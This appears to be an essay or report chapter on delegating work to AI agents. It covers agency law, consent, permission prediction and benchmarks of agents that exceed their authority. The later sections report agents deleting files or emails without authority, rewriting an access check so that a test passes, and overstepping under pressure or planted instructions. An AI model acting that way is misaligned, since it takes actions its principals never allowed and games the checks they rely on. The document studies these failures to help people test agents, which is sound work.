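Answering a survey question about manners is much easier than remembering them during a task, because the question already describes the behaviour and the situation. An agent organising a retreat has to notice for itself that a norm applies, and often has to find a fact before it can follow the norm.

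The benchmark by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tests this more demanding skill in 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a short request and a list of actions it can take, but it has to discover the relevant circumstances by looking and can't ask the user anything. A scenario usually has three to five criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

The best of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, and no category was easy. The model met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario, which means many of its failures were near misses.

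| Category | Scenarios | GPT-5.2-pro | Best model in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | 51.4% | GPT-5.2-pro, 51.4% |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | 48.2% | Claude Opus 4.5, 50.0% |
| Privacy and security | 46 | 47.8% | GPT-5.2-pro, 47.8% |
| Accessibility | 33 | 42.4% | GPT-5, 48.5% |

These figures describe performance on hard cases. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a model revise draft scenarios to make them harder until an agent failed or the model reached a limit on revisions. They then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one other met every criterion. This excluded anything that all the models passed, which presumably included most of the obvious cases. The figures therefore don't show that agents overlook half of what their users leave unsaid, and agents could do much better on ordinary errands.

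Some of the criteria also have little to do with norms. In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's wireless earphones so that each can listen to a podcast with one ear. The agent has to switch the sound to mono, because otherwise each person would hear only one channel. Knowing to do this is practical know-how, and people wouldn't condemn an assistant for lacking it.

The analysis of failures is more useful to a delegator than the pass rate. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met some criteria but not others, concentrating on cases where the agent could have found the missing information. Agents often acted without first checking for relevant information, such as what was on the calendar. They also turned on a main feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. An agent planning the retreat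 would make the same mistakes if it shortlisted hotels before reading the staff's reply forms, booked a step-free room but a coach with steps, or opened everyone's calendars to find a date and didn't close them afterwards.

An agent could make any of those mistakes while knowing the norm. The benchmark can't confirm this for any particular failure, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not ask each model to state the requirement it had missed. Still, when a model that can predict American manners better than nearly any American deletes files without checking for a backup, it has probably failed to apply a norm it already knows.

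Progress has been uneven. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. Labelbox, the company behind Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's benchmark, updated its leaderboard on 10 March 2026. It covers 30 models and has a new leader, Claude Opus 4.6, at 53.2%. More reasoning effort helped some models a lot and made others slightly worse. Models released since March may do better, but this record is a reason to test a new agent instead of assuming it has improved.

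Following norms also involves repairing breaches. Suppose the agent forgets to release the rooms at another hotel, so the hotel turns away a wedding party. The agent now has to judge how the hotel will react and what would put things right. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares models' predictions of such reactions with human judgments and finds that models underestimate how often people respond with compassion and attempts at repair. This complicates Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal that agents should predict which actions people would condemn, because an agent could correctly predict disapproval and still misjudge what people will do next.

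### Whether norms for people apply to an agent

Most of what a model has learned about manners concerns how people treat each other. But the hotel is dealing with an AI system acting for a firm, and might judge the same conduct differently.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with two games that economists use to study fairness. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other must accept it. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. A total of 2,658 people in Britain and the United States rated how socially appropriate each possible choice was. They earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report the norm instead of their own opinion.

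For the dictator game, 1,153 British participants rated how appropriate each of the 11 ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds was. Half of them read that a person had made the split and half that a person had delegated it to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split most appropriate, so the central norm applied to the model too. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits less appropriate when they came from a model, including the equal split and every split that favoured the model's side. The largest gap was for giving away £4, which was rated about 0.2 lower for the model on a scale from −1 to 1.

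Results from the ultimatum game, with 1,505 American participants, were more mixed. People thought it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a model than the same offer from a person. But they thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from a model, apparently because the model was giving away too much of its principal's money. They considered a model's own rejections no less appropriate than a person's.

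If these attitudes extend to business, the retreat agent may turn down a poor quote as freely as an employee would, but it has less room to propose a lopsided deal. Suppose a burst pipe forces the retreat to move, leaving a £1,000 loss to divide between the firm and the hotel. The hotel might tolerate a manager's opening suggestion that it bear £600 but resent the same suggestion from the firm's agent. The agent also shouldn't win goodwill by letting the firm bear £800.

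That extrapolates a long way from an abstract, single-round game. Niszczota and Antoniou measured judgments rather than behaviour, and only in two rich Western countries. They note that an earlier experiment on behaviour found people less likely to reject generous offers from an AI system than from a human, the opposite of what the appropriateness ratings would suggest. The safest conclusion is that "behave as a decent employee would" is a good starting point for an agent but may be slightly too permissive when the agent divides money.

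There may also be no custom for questions that only arise for an AI system. A human organiser never has to decide whether to tell a hotel that she is human, so a model can't learn from ordinary office manners when an agent should say that it is an AI. The firm should decide when the agent does so.

### Which norms to write into M3

A delegator can check a mandate by listing the people the agent will deal with and asking whose customs apply to each. Suppose a manager at a British firm has given an agent M3, and most of the staff live in Britain. If the hotel is also in Britain, she can leave ordinary courtesy out of the mandate. If the best venue is in Istanbul, she should add what she knows about dealing with hotels there, starting with everyday business matters such as haggling, since models know least about how those vary.

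Following a norm may also depend on a fact that the agent has to look up. In that case, writing down the norm achieves little, because the agent probably knows it already. "Read the reply forms before you shortlist venues" is more useful than "Be considerate of people with disabilities", because it tells the agent when and where to look.

| Norm in M3 | If everyone is in one society | If the venue, guests or suppliers are elsewhere |
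|---|---|---|
| Don't invent a rival's quote | Leave unstated | Leave unstated |
| Release rooms the firm no longer needs | Write a step: "Release the other hotels on the day you book" | Write the same step |
| Make the retreat suitable for every guest | Write a step: "Read the reply forms before you shortlist venues" | Write the same step |
| Haggle only as far as is polite | Leave unstated | Write down what is usual, or name someone local to ask |
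| Choose suitable food, drink and evening activities | Leave unstated, apart from what the reply forms mention | Write down what the guests or the venue would find awkward |
| Share an unexpected loss fairly | Write down: "Refer disputes about money to me" | Write the same line |
| Tell suppliers that they are dealing with an AI agent | Write down | Write down |

The rule against the false quote can stay unstated, even in Istanbul, because Anthropic and OpenAI expect their models to be honest everywhere. How hard to haggle depends partly on local custom, so that may need to be stated. A firm with a team in Riyadh should fill in the right-hand column even for a retreat in Leeds, because the guests may come from different countries.

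The manager could ask the agent whether business manners in Turkey differ much from those in Britain, and look into any specific differences it lists. An answer of "not much" would be weak evidence, because underestimating such differences is the error that Eriksson and colleagues found. A second model would probably make the same error. An employee who has worked in Istanbul, or the hotel's own events coordinator, would be a better source.

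Before giving the agent access to email, the manager can test the remaining lines by having it draft its first message to the hotel and list what it will look up before choosing a venue. Mistakes in the draft do no harm at this stage. Even if a good draft shows that the agent knows the norms, she should still check after the booking that it has released the rooms held at the other hotels. With M4 she would need to repeat the test for each new country or group of guests, because a wider mandate may bring in norms that didn't apply to the retreat.

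## When permission can be implied or predicted, and when it must be given

Unlike a shared norm, permission to spend a firm's money has to come from the firm, which often gives it without mentioning the specific act. Agency law has rules for working out how much a short instruction authorizes. These rules are a useful guide for AI agents, but they apply only by analogy, because in law an agent has to be a person. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook author, writes that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary.

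### How agency law fills silence

The standard American account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges often follow although no legislature enacted it. The firm in the retreat example is British, but DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, suggests in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that agency law may differ less between common-law countries than other areas of law do.

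Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way. The belief must be based on what the principal has said or done. Section 2.02 extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, calls this implied authority. For example, a driver told to take a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense.

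Whether the agent has authority to sign a contract with a £2,000 deposit depends on its mandate. M1 gives no authority to sign anything, because making a list doesn't require a contract. M2 probably gives that authority, because the agent can't book a hotel without accepting its terms, and hotels commonly ask for deposits. M3 is less certain. Organising the retreat includes booking a venue, but another suitable hotel might offer a refundable deposit. If the agent has read a finance policy that reserves contracts above £500 for a director, it has no authority to sign, because section 2.02 includes everything the agent has notice of. If there is no such policy and every hotel requires a deposit, permission to pay it may be implied. An agent that reasonably signs on that basis has done nothing legally wrong, but it may still have misjudged what the manager wanted, and the firm would lose £2,000.

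Authority to sign a contract doesn't cover every term the other side puts in it. In an Open Casebook exercise, Paul asks Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign the purchase agreement. But if the seller bullied Paul at school and has added a clause sending Paul's claims about the bullying to arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign. In 2018, a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer couldn't bind a client to an arbitration agreement in a hospital's admission form. Similarly, M2 would not authorize a hotel contract that also committed the firm to the same chain for three years.

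Past dealings affect how a reasonable agent would interpret an instruction. If the manager accepted similar deposits for the last three retreats, the agent has better grounds for paying this one. If she always uses "book" to mean "reserve provisionally", an agent that knows this must follow her usage, because under section 2.02 a meaning known to the agent takes priority over the ordinary one. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, adds that an agent should read instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. Last year's deposits are therefore weak evidence of permission if the manager has since announced a spending freeze.

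Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when events should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree, even if the principal says nothing. For example, if half the staff resign in March, the agent should stop booking rooms for 40. So an agent can lose a permission because the principal would probably refuse, but predicted approval can create a permission only if something the principal said or did supports it.

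An agent without permission may still bind the firm. It has apparent authority if the hotel reasonably believes it can sign and that belief is traceable to the firm's own conduct, such as giving the agent a company email address and letting it negotiate. According to DeMott, restrictions a principal imposes privately don't defeat apparent authority. If the firm wants its £500 limit to protect it against the hotel, it should tell the hotel about the limit.

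The firm can also approve a contract after it has been signed, which lawyers call ratification. If the manager knows the terms and says "fine" or lets the staff use the rooms, the firm has generally adopted the contract as if it had authorized the signature from the start. It must accept the whole contract, so it can't keep the rooms and refuse to pay the deposit. Approval generally doesn't count if the manager didn't know important facts. An agent shouldn't sign in the hope of ratification, because it has no permission when it signs, and apparent authority may bind the firm before the manager can refuse.

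### Acts that a general grant leaves out

Some permissions are too risky to infer even from very broad wording. A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person, the agent, to manage the affairs of another, the principal. Many US states base their rules for these documents on a model statute, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. Under the Act, a principal can authorize an agent "to do all acts that a principal could do". That wording lets the agent sell the principal's house, settle lawsuits and make contracts with anyone on terms the agent finds agreeable, but it doesn't by itself let the agent give away any of the principal's money, even $50.

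Section 201(a) lists the acts that need an express grant:

- making a gift
- creating, changing or ending a trust during the principal's lifetime
- creating or changing survivorship rights, which pass shared property to the surviving owner
- naming or changing the beneficiary of an asset such as an insurance policy
- delegating the agent's authority to someone else
- waiving the principal's right to benefit from certain annuities and retirement plans
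- using powers that the principal holds on behalf of other people
- refusing property that would otherwise come to the principal, an entry that states may leave out

According to the official comment, these acts put the principal's property and estate plan at risk, and although an agent may need to perform some of them, the principal should decide on each.

These acts probably need express permission because a general instruction provides little evidence that the principal wants them. The amount of money can't be the whole reason, since a house is worth more than most gifts. An agent selling a house can compare the price with the market, but no market price shows whether the principal wants to give a nephew a gift. A change of beneficiary may also go unnoticed until the principal dies, when it is too late to object. The agent may have something to gain too. Unless the document provides otherwise,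 section 201(b) bars agents who aren't the principal's spouse, ancestors or descendants from using their powers to give themselves an interest in the principal's property.

The Act's prefatory note, in a copy held by the Maine Legislature, adds a practical reason. Banks and others must generally accept an agent's authority and are not expected to investigate the agent, so the Act relies partly on stricter requirements when the principal grants the power. A hotel that receives a signed contract is also unlikely to investigate the firm's agent.

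States have changed which powers require an express grant. The uniform text treats reading the principal's communications as incidental to other work, but Vermont's list of twelve powers that require an express grant, reproduced by FindLaw, includes authority over the content of electronic communications. This is a useful precedent for a firm deciding whether "organise the retreat" lets an agent search the manager's inbox.

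A firm could write a similar list for M4. It might require express approval before the agent donates leftover budget to charity, waives a refund or passes its authority to another agent. An ordinary deposit wouldn't belong on a list modelled on the Act, because it is part of the price of something the firm wants. A firm that objects to deposits should exclude them explicitly when it grants broad authority.

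Conflicts of interest also need specific consent. Suppose a hotel chain pays the agent's developer a commission on every booking. If the developer were legally the firm's agent, section 8.02 would forbid it from taking the commission without the firm's consent. Under section 8.06, the developer would have to disclose all material facts, and the consent would have to cover either that transaction or a type of transaction the firm could reasonably expect. DeMott contrasts this with a principal's consent to ordinary transactions, which expresses her will in advance and can bind her to a later deal she no longer wants.

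The developer may reply that it isn't the firm's agent. DeMott describes a case in which customers objected that Priceline kept the difference between their bids for hotel rooms and the hotels' lower rates. They argued that Priceline was their agent and should have told them, but they lost because the court found no agency relationship. The firm should therefore ask about commissions before it chooses an AI agent.

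### Whether a correct prediction amounts to consent

Agency law looks for both a wish and some outward sign of it. Philosophers disagree about which of them makes an act permissible.

In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), Heidi Hurd argues that consent is a state of mind, and that to consent to another person's act is to intend it. Larry Alexander, in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)* from the same year, also treats consent as a state of mind but describes it as choosing to forgo an objection. On either account, words are only evidence of consent. This view is attractive because permissions protect a person's control over her own affairs, so what she has decided should determine what others may do.

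Suppose the manager decides that the agent should pay the deposit but forgets to send the message. The agent infers her decision from her notes and signs. On the mental-state view, it hasn't wronged her, because she had already consented. Signing on a hunch would still have been reckless, but a good enough prediction would remove that objection too.

In *Yes Means Yes*, Tom Dougherty (2015) defends the opposing view that consent requires communication. One argument for this view is an analogy with promising. Someone who privately resolves to lend a friend money hasn't promised anything and can change his mind without breaking his word. Similarly, the manager can drop her lunchtime decision without telling anyone, because she hasn't yet given the agent permission. Communication needn't involve words, since a bidder at an auction can make an offer by raising a paddle. But on this view, an agent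 that correctly guesses the manager's decision and signs has acted without permission.

The manager may well have no opinion on a contract she hasn't seen. A model that predicts her approval is then predicting what she would say if asked, and neither view straightforwardly treats that as consent. Ronald Dworkin (1973) argued similarly in *The Original Position*, an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. It would be unfair to make him sell it at that price on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. The manager is in a similar position if she would have approved the deposit on Monday but hears on Tuesday that the directors may postpone the retreat.

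Dworkin thought a hypothetical agreement could still help show that something is fair. If poker players find the deck is a card short, one may argue that they would all have agreed beforehand to throw in the hand. The argument works because throwing in the hand is obviously fair, not because anyone agreed to it. Similarly, "she would have approved" may show that the deposit was a sensible purchase, but not that the agent was entitled to make it.

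| The manager's position on the deposit | Consent as a state of mind | Consent as communication | Actual authority in the Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has decided to pay but told nobody | Yes | No | Only if the mandate already implied it |
| Hasn't considered it but would agree if asked | No | No | Only if the mandate already implied it |
| Clicks "approve" without reading the request | Doubtful | Yes, unless the request misled her | Yes, if the agent reasonably takes the click as assent |
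| Has written "sign any venue contract you are sure I would accept, up to £2,000" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent's belief is reasonable |

A standing disposition to agree to a contract shouldn't count as consent to it. If it did, Dworkin would have consented on Monday to sell his painting, and anyone who could predict the manager's decisions well enough could spend her money. A defender of prediction could reply that housemates borrow each other's milk without asking, but custom usually allows this, and the borrower can replace the milk. Surgeons treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, but only because nobody can ask them and waiting may be dangerous. A Friday deadline for a hotel doesn't justify the same assumption if the manager is answering her email.

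The view that permission is a mental state is more plausible for an individual booking her own holiday than for a firm. A manager may want to book a hotel while the finance director objects, and the firm has no mind of its own that could settle the matter. Firms avoid this problem by announcing who can approve what. An agent working for a firm should therefore treat permission as something that an authorized person communicates, either directly or through the task they delegate.

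The manager can make it legitimate for the agent to rely on prediction by giving it standing permission to act on its own judgment of what she would accept, as in the last row of the table. How good that judgment is can then be tested empirically.

### Predicting permissions from past answers

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well a model could predict whether people would let an AI assistant share particular data with particular tools. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. For tasks such as booking travel, participants could always allow sharing, allow it once and be asked next time, refuse it once and be asked next time, or never allow it.

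The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to predict the answers. They gave it the person's age range, education, attitudes to privacy and any past decisions, along with recommendations from a second model that looked for people with similar answers.

Without past decisions, the system was right 66.9% of the time. A history of one to four queries added 10.8 percentage points, and a person's full available history (4 to 16 queries) brought accuracy to 85.1%. The system reached 94.4% accuracy when it answered only if it was confident, but it then left 74.1% of cases undecided.

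The table converts these results into errors per 100 decisions. The split between the two kinds of error comes from the published error rates and the overall proportion of "always" and "never" answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong per 100 decided | Data wrongly shared | Data wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 69.3% | 30.7 | 30.7 | 0 |
| No past decisions | 66.9% | 33.1 | About 9 | About 24 |
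| History of 1–4 queries | 77.7% | 22.3 | About 8 | About 14 |
| Full history | 85.1% | 14.9 | About 5 | About 10 |
| Full history, confident answers only | 94.4% | 5.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

A rule of always sharing would have been more accurate than the system that had no history, because people allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. But all of that rule's errors would have involved sharing data that people wanted to keep private, compared with fewer than a third of the system's errors. If revealing private data does more harm than asking an unnecessary question, the system is safer even though it is less accurate.

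The confident setting makes few mistakes partly because it decides few requests. Out of 100, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong and leave the other 74 to the user. Those 74 may be the requests the user most wanted help with.

Among pairs of people who answered the same requests, 69.7% had similar preferences for at least 60% of the types of data. People agreed much more about music listening history than about payment details, where the reported spread implies a split of roughly 63 to 37. The system was also more accurate where people agreed more. It was right about accommodation details 95.4% of the time, but about payment details only 59.1%. It wrongly refused 87.5% of the payment details that people were willing to share. A newer model might make better use of a person's history, but where people are so divided, it would still need information about the individual.

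Wu and colleagues tested these predictions only on "always" and "never" answers, so the accuracy figures exclude "ask me next time." For data that the task needed, people chose "always" 33.8% of the time, "never" 10.7%, and "ask me next time" the remaining 55.5%. Even a correct prediction wouldn't satisfy people who chose "ask me next time," because they wanted to decide each time.

Past approvals can also be mistaken. When participants wrongly believed that data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model trained on such answers may accurately predict what someone will click but repeat permissions they would withdraw if they understood the task better.

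The study covers hypothetical data sharing, not contracts, so its error rates don't carry over directly to deposits, but it suggests how to limit a standing permission. The manager could write, "You may share guest numbers and dates with venues, but ask before sharing payment details." For deposits, she could name an amount and require refundable terms, because the agent can infer little about her willingness to lose money from a few approved hotel bookings.

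### Permissions that belong to other people

Some permissions belong to someone other than the manager, such as an employee's agreement to share medical details. An AI can't obtain these by predicting what the manager wants, however accurately. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the person or institution that delegates a task from the people it affects, who may bear its consequences without having agreed to anything. They argue that affected people need their own ways to receive notice, object and get a remedy.

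Suppose the retreat includes white-water rafting, and the operator wants every participant to sign a waiver. The manager can't sign for 40 adults, so she can't authorize the agent to sign for them either. Employees can give some permissions on the reply form if it states what the agent will do, such as "We will send your dietary requirements to the hotel". If one employee leaves that question blank, the agent still doesn't have her permission, even if the other 39 agree. Their similarity to her can help a model predict her answer, but they have no right to answer for her.

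Websites raise the same issue when a user wants an agent to use an account and the site's owner doesn't. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon is trying to keep a shopping assistant built into Perplexity's Comet browser out of its customers' accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorization after Amazon told it to stop, and on that reasoning the customer's consent couldn't replace Amazon's.

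The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the injunction aside on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under US hacking law. Comet runs on the customer's machine, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. The court treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

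The court therefore didn't hold that customers can give permission on Amazon's behalf. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case as one of first impression, decided on the facts presented. The result might be different for an agent that logs in directly from its developer's servers.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case has gone back to the lower court, and by 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint. In it, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling depended on how the software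 worked, so new evidence about that could matter. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, so a customer's permission may be of little practical use even if hacking law doesn't forbid the agent's visit.

If the retreat agent books through a travel site, the manager can authorize it to use the firm's account, but she should also check whether the site's terms allow agents. If they don't, the agent can email the hotel directly.

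## Testing whether an agent respects limits it was not told

As with shared norms, an agent may know which permissions a person would grant and still not notice when it needs one. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, each request named the data and the tool that would receive it, but a hotel has no reason to mention that a signature needs someone's approval.

### Building a fair test

To test whether its agent would sign a contract without authority, the firm could set up a mock hotel and inbox and give the agent M3 with an added line, "A director must approve any contract above £500." It could then run the same task without that line, and again with a vaguer one, such as "Get approval for big contracts." If the hotel, prices and tools stay the same, any consistent change in the agent's behaviour must come from the wording.

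The firm should score completion and compliance separately. Completion means the agent booked a suitable hotel, and compliance means it stayed within the firm's limits, including any it never saw. A single score could hide a violation when an agent books the right hotel with an unauthorized signature. It could also penalize an agent that has not finished the booking because it is waiting for an answer.

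Both the forbidden route and a permitted one have to work. If the agent has no means of signing, the firm learns nothing about its restraint, and if every hotel insists on an immediate signature, the agent can't finish without breaking the limit. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark AuthorizationBench for *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they checked that both routes worked by running through them for each task taken directly from a real case, before testing any agent.

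The test result also depends on the clues left in the inbox. If last year's emails show a director countersigning an £800 contract, a careful agent could work out that there is a rule. If the inbox has no trace of the rule, the agent can't infer it, so the test can only show whether the agent asks.

### What happens when a limit disappears

Huang and colleagues published AM-BENCH, a test of this design, in October 2026. They prepared 48 office and computing tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting directory permissions. Each task has one complete version and six that blur or omit the goal, the context or a constraint. They tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software that assembles what the model sees and carries out its tool calls). Each pairing of model and harness attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

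| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
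| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the instructions left out a constraint, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, but compliance fell from 98.7% to 4.7%. Agents complied in none of the runs they completed. When a goal was missing instead, agents stayed within the limits in most runs but didn't achieve the intended result.

A manager who left out the goal would soon notice, because she would get no retreat or the wrong one. If she leaves out a limit on what the agent may sign, she may get exactly the hotel she wanted and learn only when the invoice arrives that the agent signed for it without authorization.

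The score for complete instructions is more reassuring, because these agents nearly always obeyed written restrictions, at least in short tasks where the tool descriptions could repeat the warning.

### Which missing limits an agent could have guessed

Much of the fall to 4.7% probably reflects how Huang and colleagues removed the limits, rather than a collapse of judgment. In the meeting task, the agent has to find three times for a customer call and draft an invitation. In the complete version, the agent is forbidden to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the two tools that open them carry warnings that they expose private data or credentials and aren't needed. The version with the missing constraint drops the ban and both warnings, and includes the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

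A competent stranger with those instructions might well open the profile. Under the Restatement's test, she would arguably have authority to open it, because she would believe, based on the principal's own words, that the principal wanted her to. Huang and colleagues still count opening it as a violation, because they score every version against the restrictions in the complete one.

For all 48 tasks, they removed explicit warnings, thinned out the descriptions of restricted tools and kept those tools available under plausible names. An invitation like the one in the meeting task was optional. Some clues remained. In a task about directory permissions, one restricted tool's name included the words "shadow audit packet", which might make a system administrator pause because Unix systems keep password data in a file called "shadow".

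Huang and colleagues don't say how many of the limits a careful reader could have recovered, but the scores suggest that there were few. None of the 2,880 runs with a missing constraint finished the task within the limits, whatever the model or harness. In the ambiguous versions, which kept some form of restriction, a third of runs did. We would expect every system to score zero if the necessary information was absent, so that score can't be used to tell a perceptive agent from a careless one.

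Other benchmarks contain limits that are easier to infer. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete, and whose agent deletes some of them. She asked only for suggestions, much as M1 asks only for a list. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to tidy a folder in which one old-looking file held the only copy of a live system's credentials. An agent could have discovered this by opening the file. In another of the paper's scenarios, a software test failed with the message "unauthorized" and the user wanted it to pass. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rewrote the access check to let everybody through.

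Ji and colleagues made some instructions vague by referring to "the old one" when several objects fitted the description. The agent can't work out which object the user meant by reasoning, but it can detect the ambiguity.

| What the agent does | Could a careful stranger infer the limit? | What the mistake is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes emails after a request for suggestions | Yes, from the instruction | Misreading or disregarding the mandate |
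| Deletes the only copy of some credentials while tidying | Yes, after opening the file | Failing to check before destroying something |
| Deletes one of several objects that "the old one" could mean | No, but the gap is visible | Guessing instead of asking |
| Opens a forbidden profile after an invitation to use helpful material | No, and the gap is hidden | An instruction that needed another line |

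The firm's £500 limit is most like the vague reference to "the old one". A stranger couldn't guess the figure, but she would know that firms usually restrict who can sign contracts, so she would have reason to ask.

### Overstepping when the instruction implied the limit

AuthorizationBench, also from October 2026, is a better test of inference because many of its limits follow from the instruction. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authorization, from sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers. They adapted these into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent. For each task they wrote down the instruction, what counted as finishing, and specific actions that the instruction didn't authorize.

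Every task was run with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one of the unauthorized actions in 19.2% of them. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, and the highest was 26.6%, for Z.ai's GLM 5.3. The rate was nearly the same, 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task.

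Some of these failures come from not asking the user rather than from poor inference. In these tasks, a phrase has two sensible readings, and the agent picks the one the user didn't mean. Whether an agent crossed a limit can also be a matter of opinion. In one task, the user wanted a list of performance dates sent to a booking agent, and the AI agent added the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer thought the extra details were unauthorized, while the AI judge treated them as harmless context. The two disagreed on only 3 of the 100 runs that the reviewer checked.

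Agents overstepped about as often whether or not it would do damage. In 91 pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues kept the unauthorized action the same but changed whether it would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when it would and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. A test that counted only harmful outcomes would have missed more than a third of the overstepping the researchers found.

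UnderSpecBench, by Ji and colleagues, found a similar result for coding agents, which acted in 65.5% of runs in a contained setting and 64.0% in a shared or live one. People often check whether they have permission when the stakes are high, but higher stakes barely changed how often these agents acted. Only the wording of the instruction conveyed the danger, so a more prominent warning might have had more effect.

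More reasoning effort didn't reliably help either. In AuthorizationBench, the overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9% while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. One possible explanation is that an agent can think for a long time about how to secure the rooms without considering whether it is allowed to sign for them.

Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. In 87 pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under pressures such as a tempting shortcut or a persuasive colleague with no authority, and in 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction or a forged approval. A friendly hotel salesperson who tells the agent that everyone signs first and sorts out the paperwork later may therefore be a greater risk to the firm than a command hidden in a web page.

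### Whether agents asked

Agents in AM-BENCH asked a question in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but only 4.9% of runs with a missing constraint. An agent can usually carry on without permission, but not without knowing what to produce. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer or the possible damage grew. They suggest that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches the user meant.

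Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-BENCH, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. On tasks with missing constraints, this raised the share of runs that both finished and complied from 0.0% to 3.2%, and the compliance rate from 4.7% to 9.4%.

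The gain is small because agents asked a question in only 4.9% of runs. By this estimate, about 65% of those runs would have succeeded, which is 3.2% of all runs. Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the answer supplies everything that was missing and leaves out any violation the agent committed before it asked.

Zhang and colleagues had another model play the principal. It replied whenever an agent contacted it and refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the principal before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

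This is a correlation, and asking may not be what kept agents within bounds. Agents may have asked more often in tasks where the boundary was easier to see, and those that started cautiously may have been more likely both to ask and to hold back. The 14.0% figure may also understate the benefit of asking first. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked something, but in 214 of these it asked only after it had first overstepped, too late for the question to prevent that. An experiment that required a random half of the agents to ask before acting would better show whether asking helps.

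A real manager would also be a less dependable check than the simulated one. She may be in a meeting when a request arrives, or approve it without reading it.

The harness affects how often an agent asks questions. Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini model in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in another called OpenCode. The model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. A firm should test the product it intends to use, because results for the same model in other software may not carry over.

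### What writing the limit down achieves

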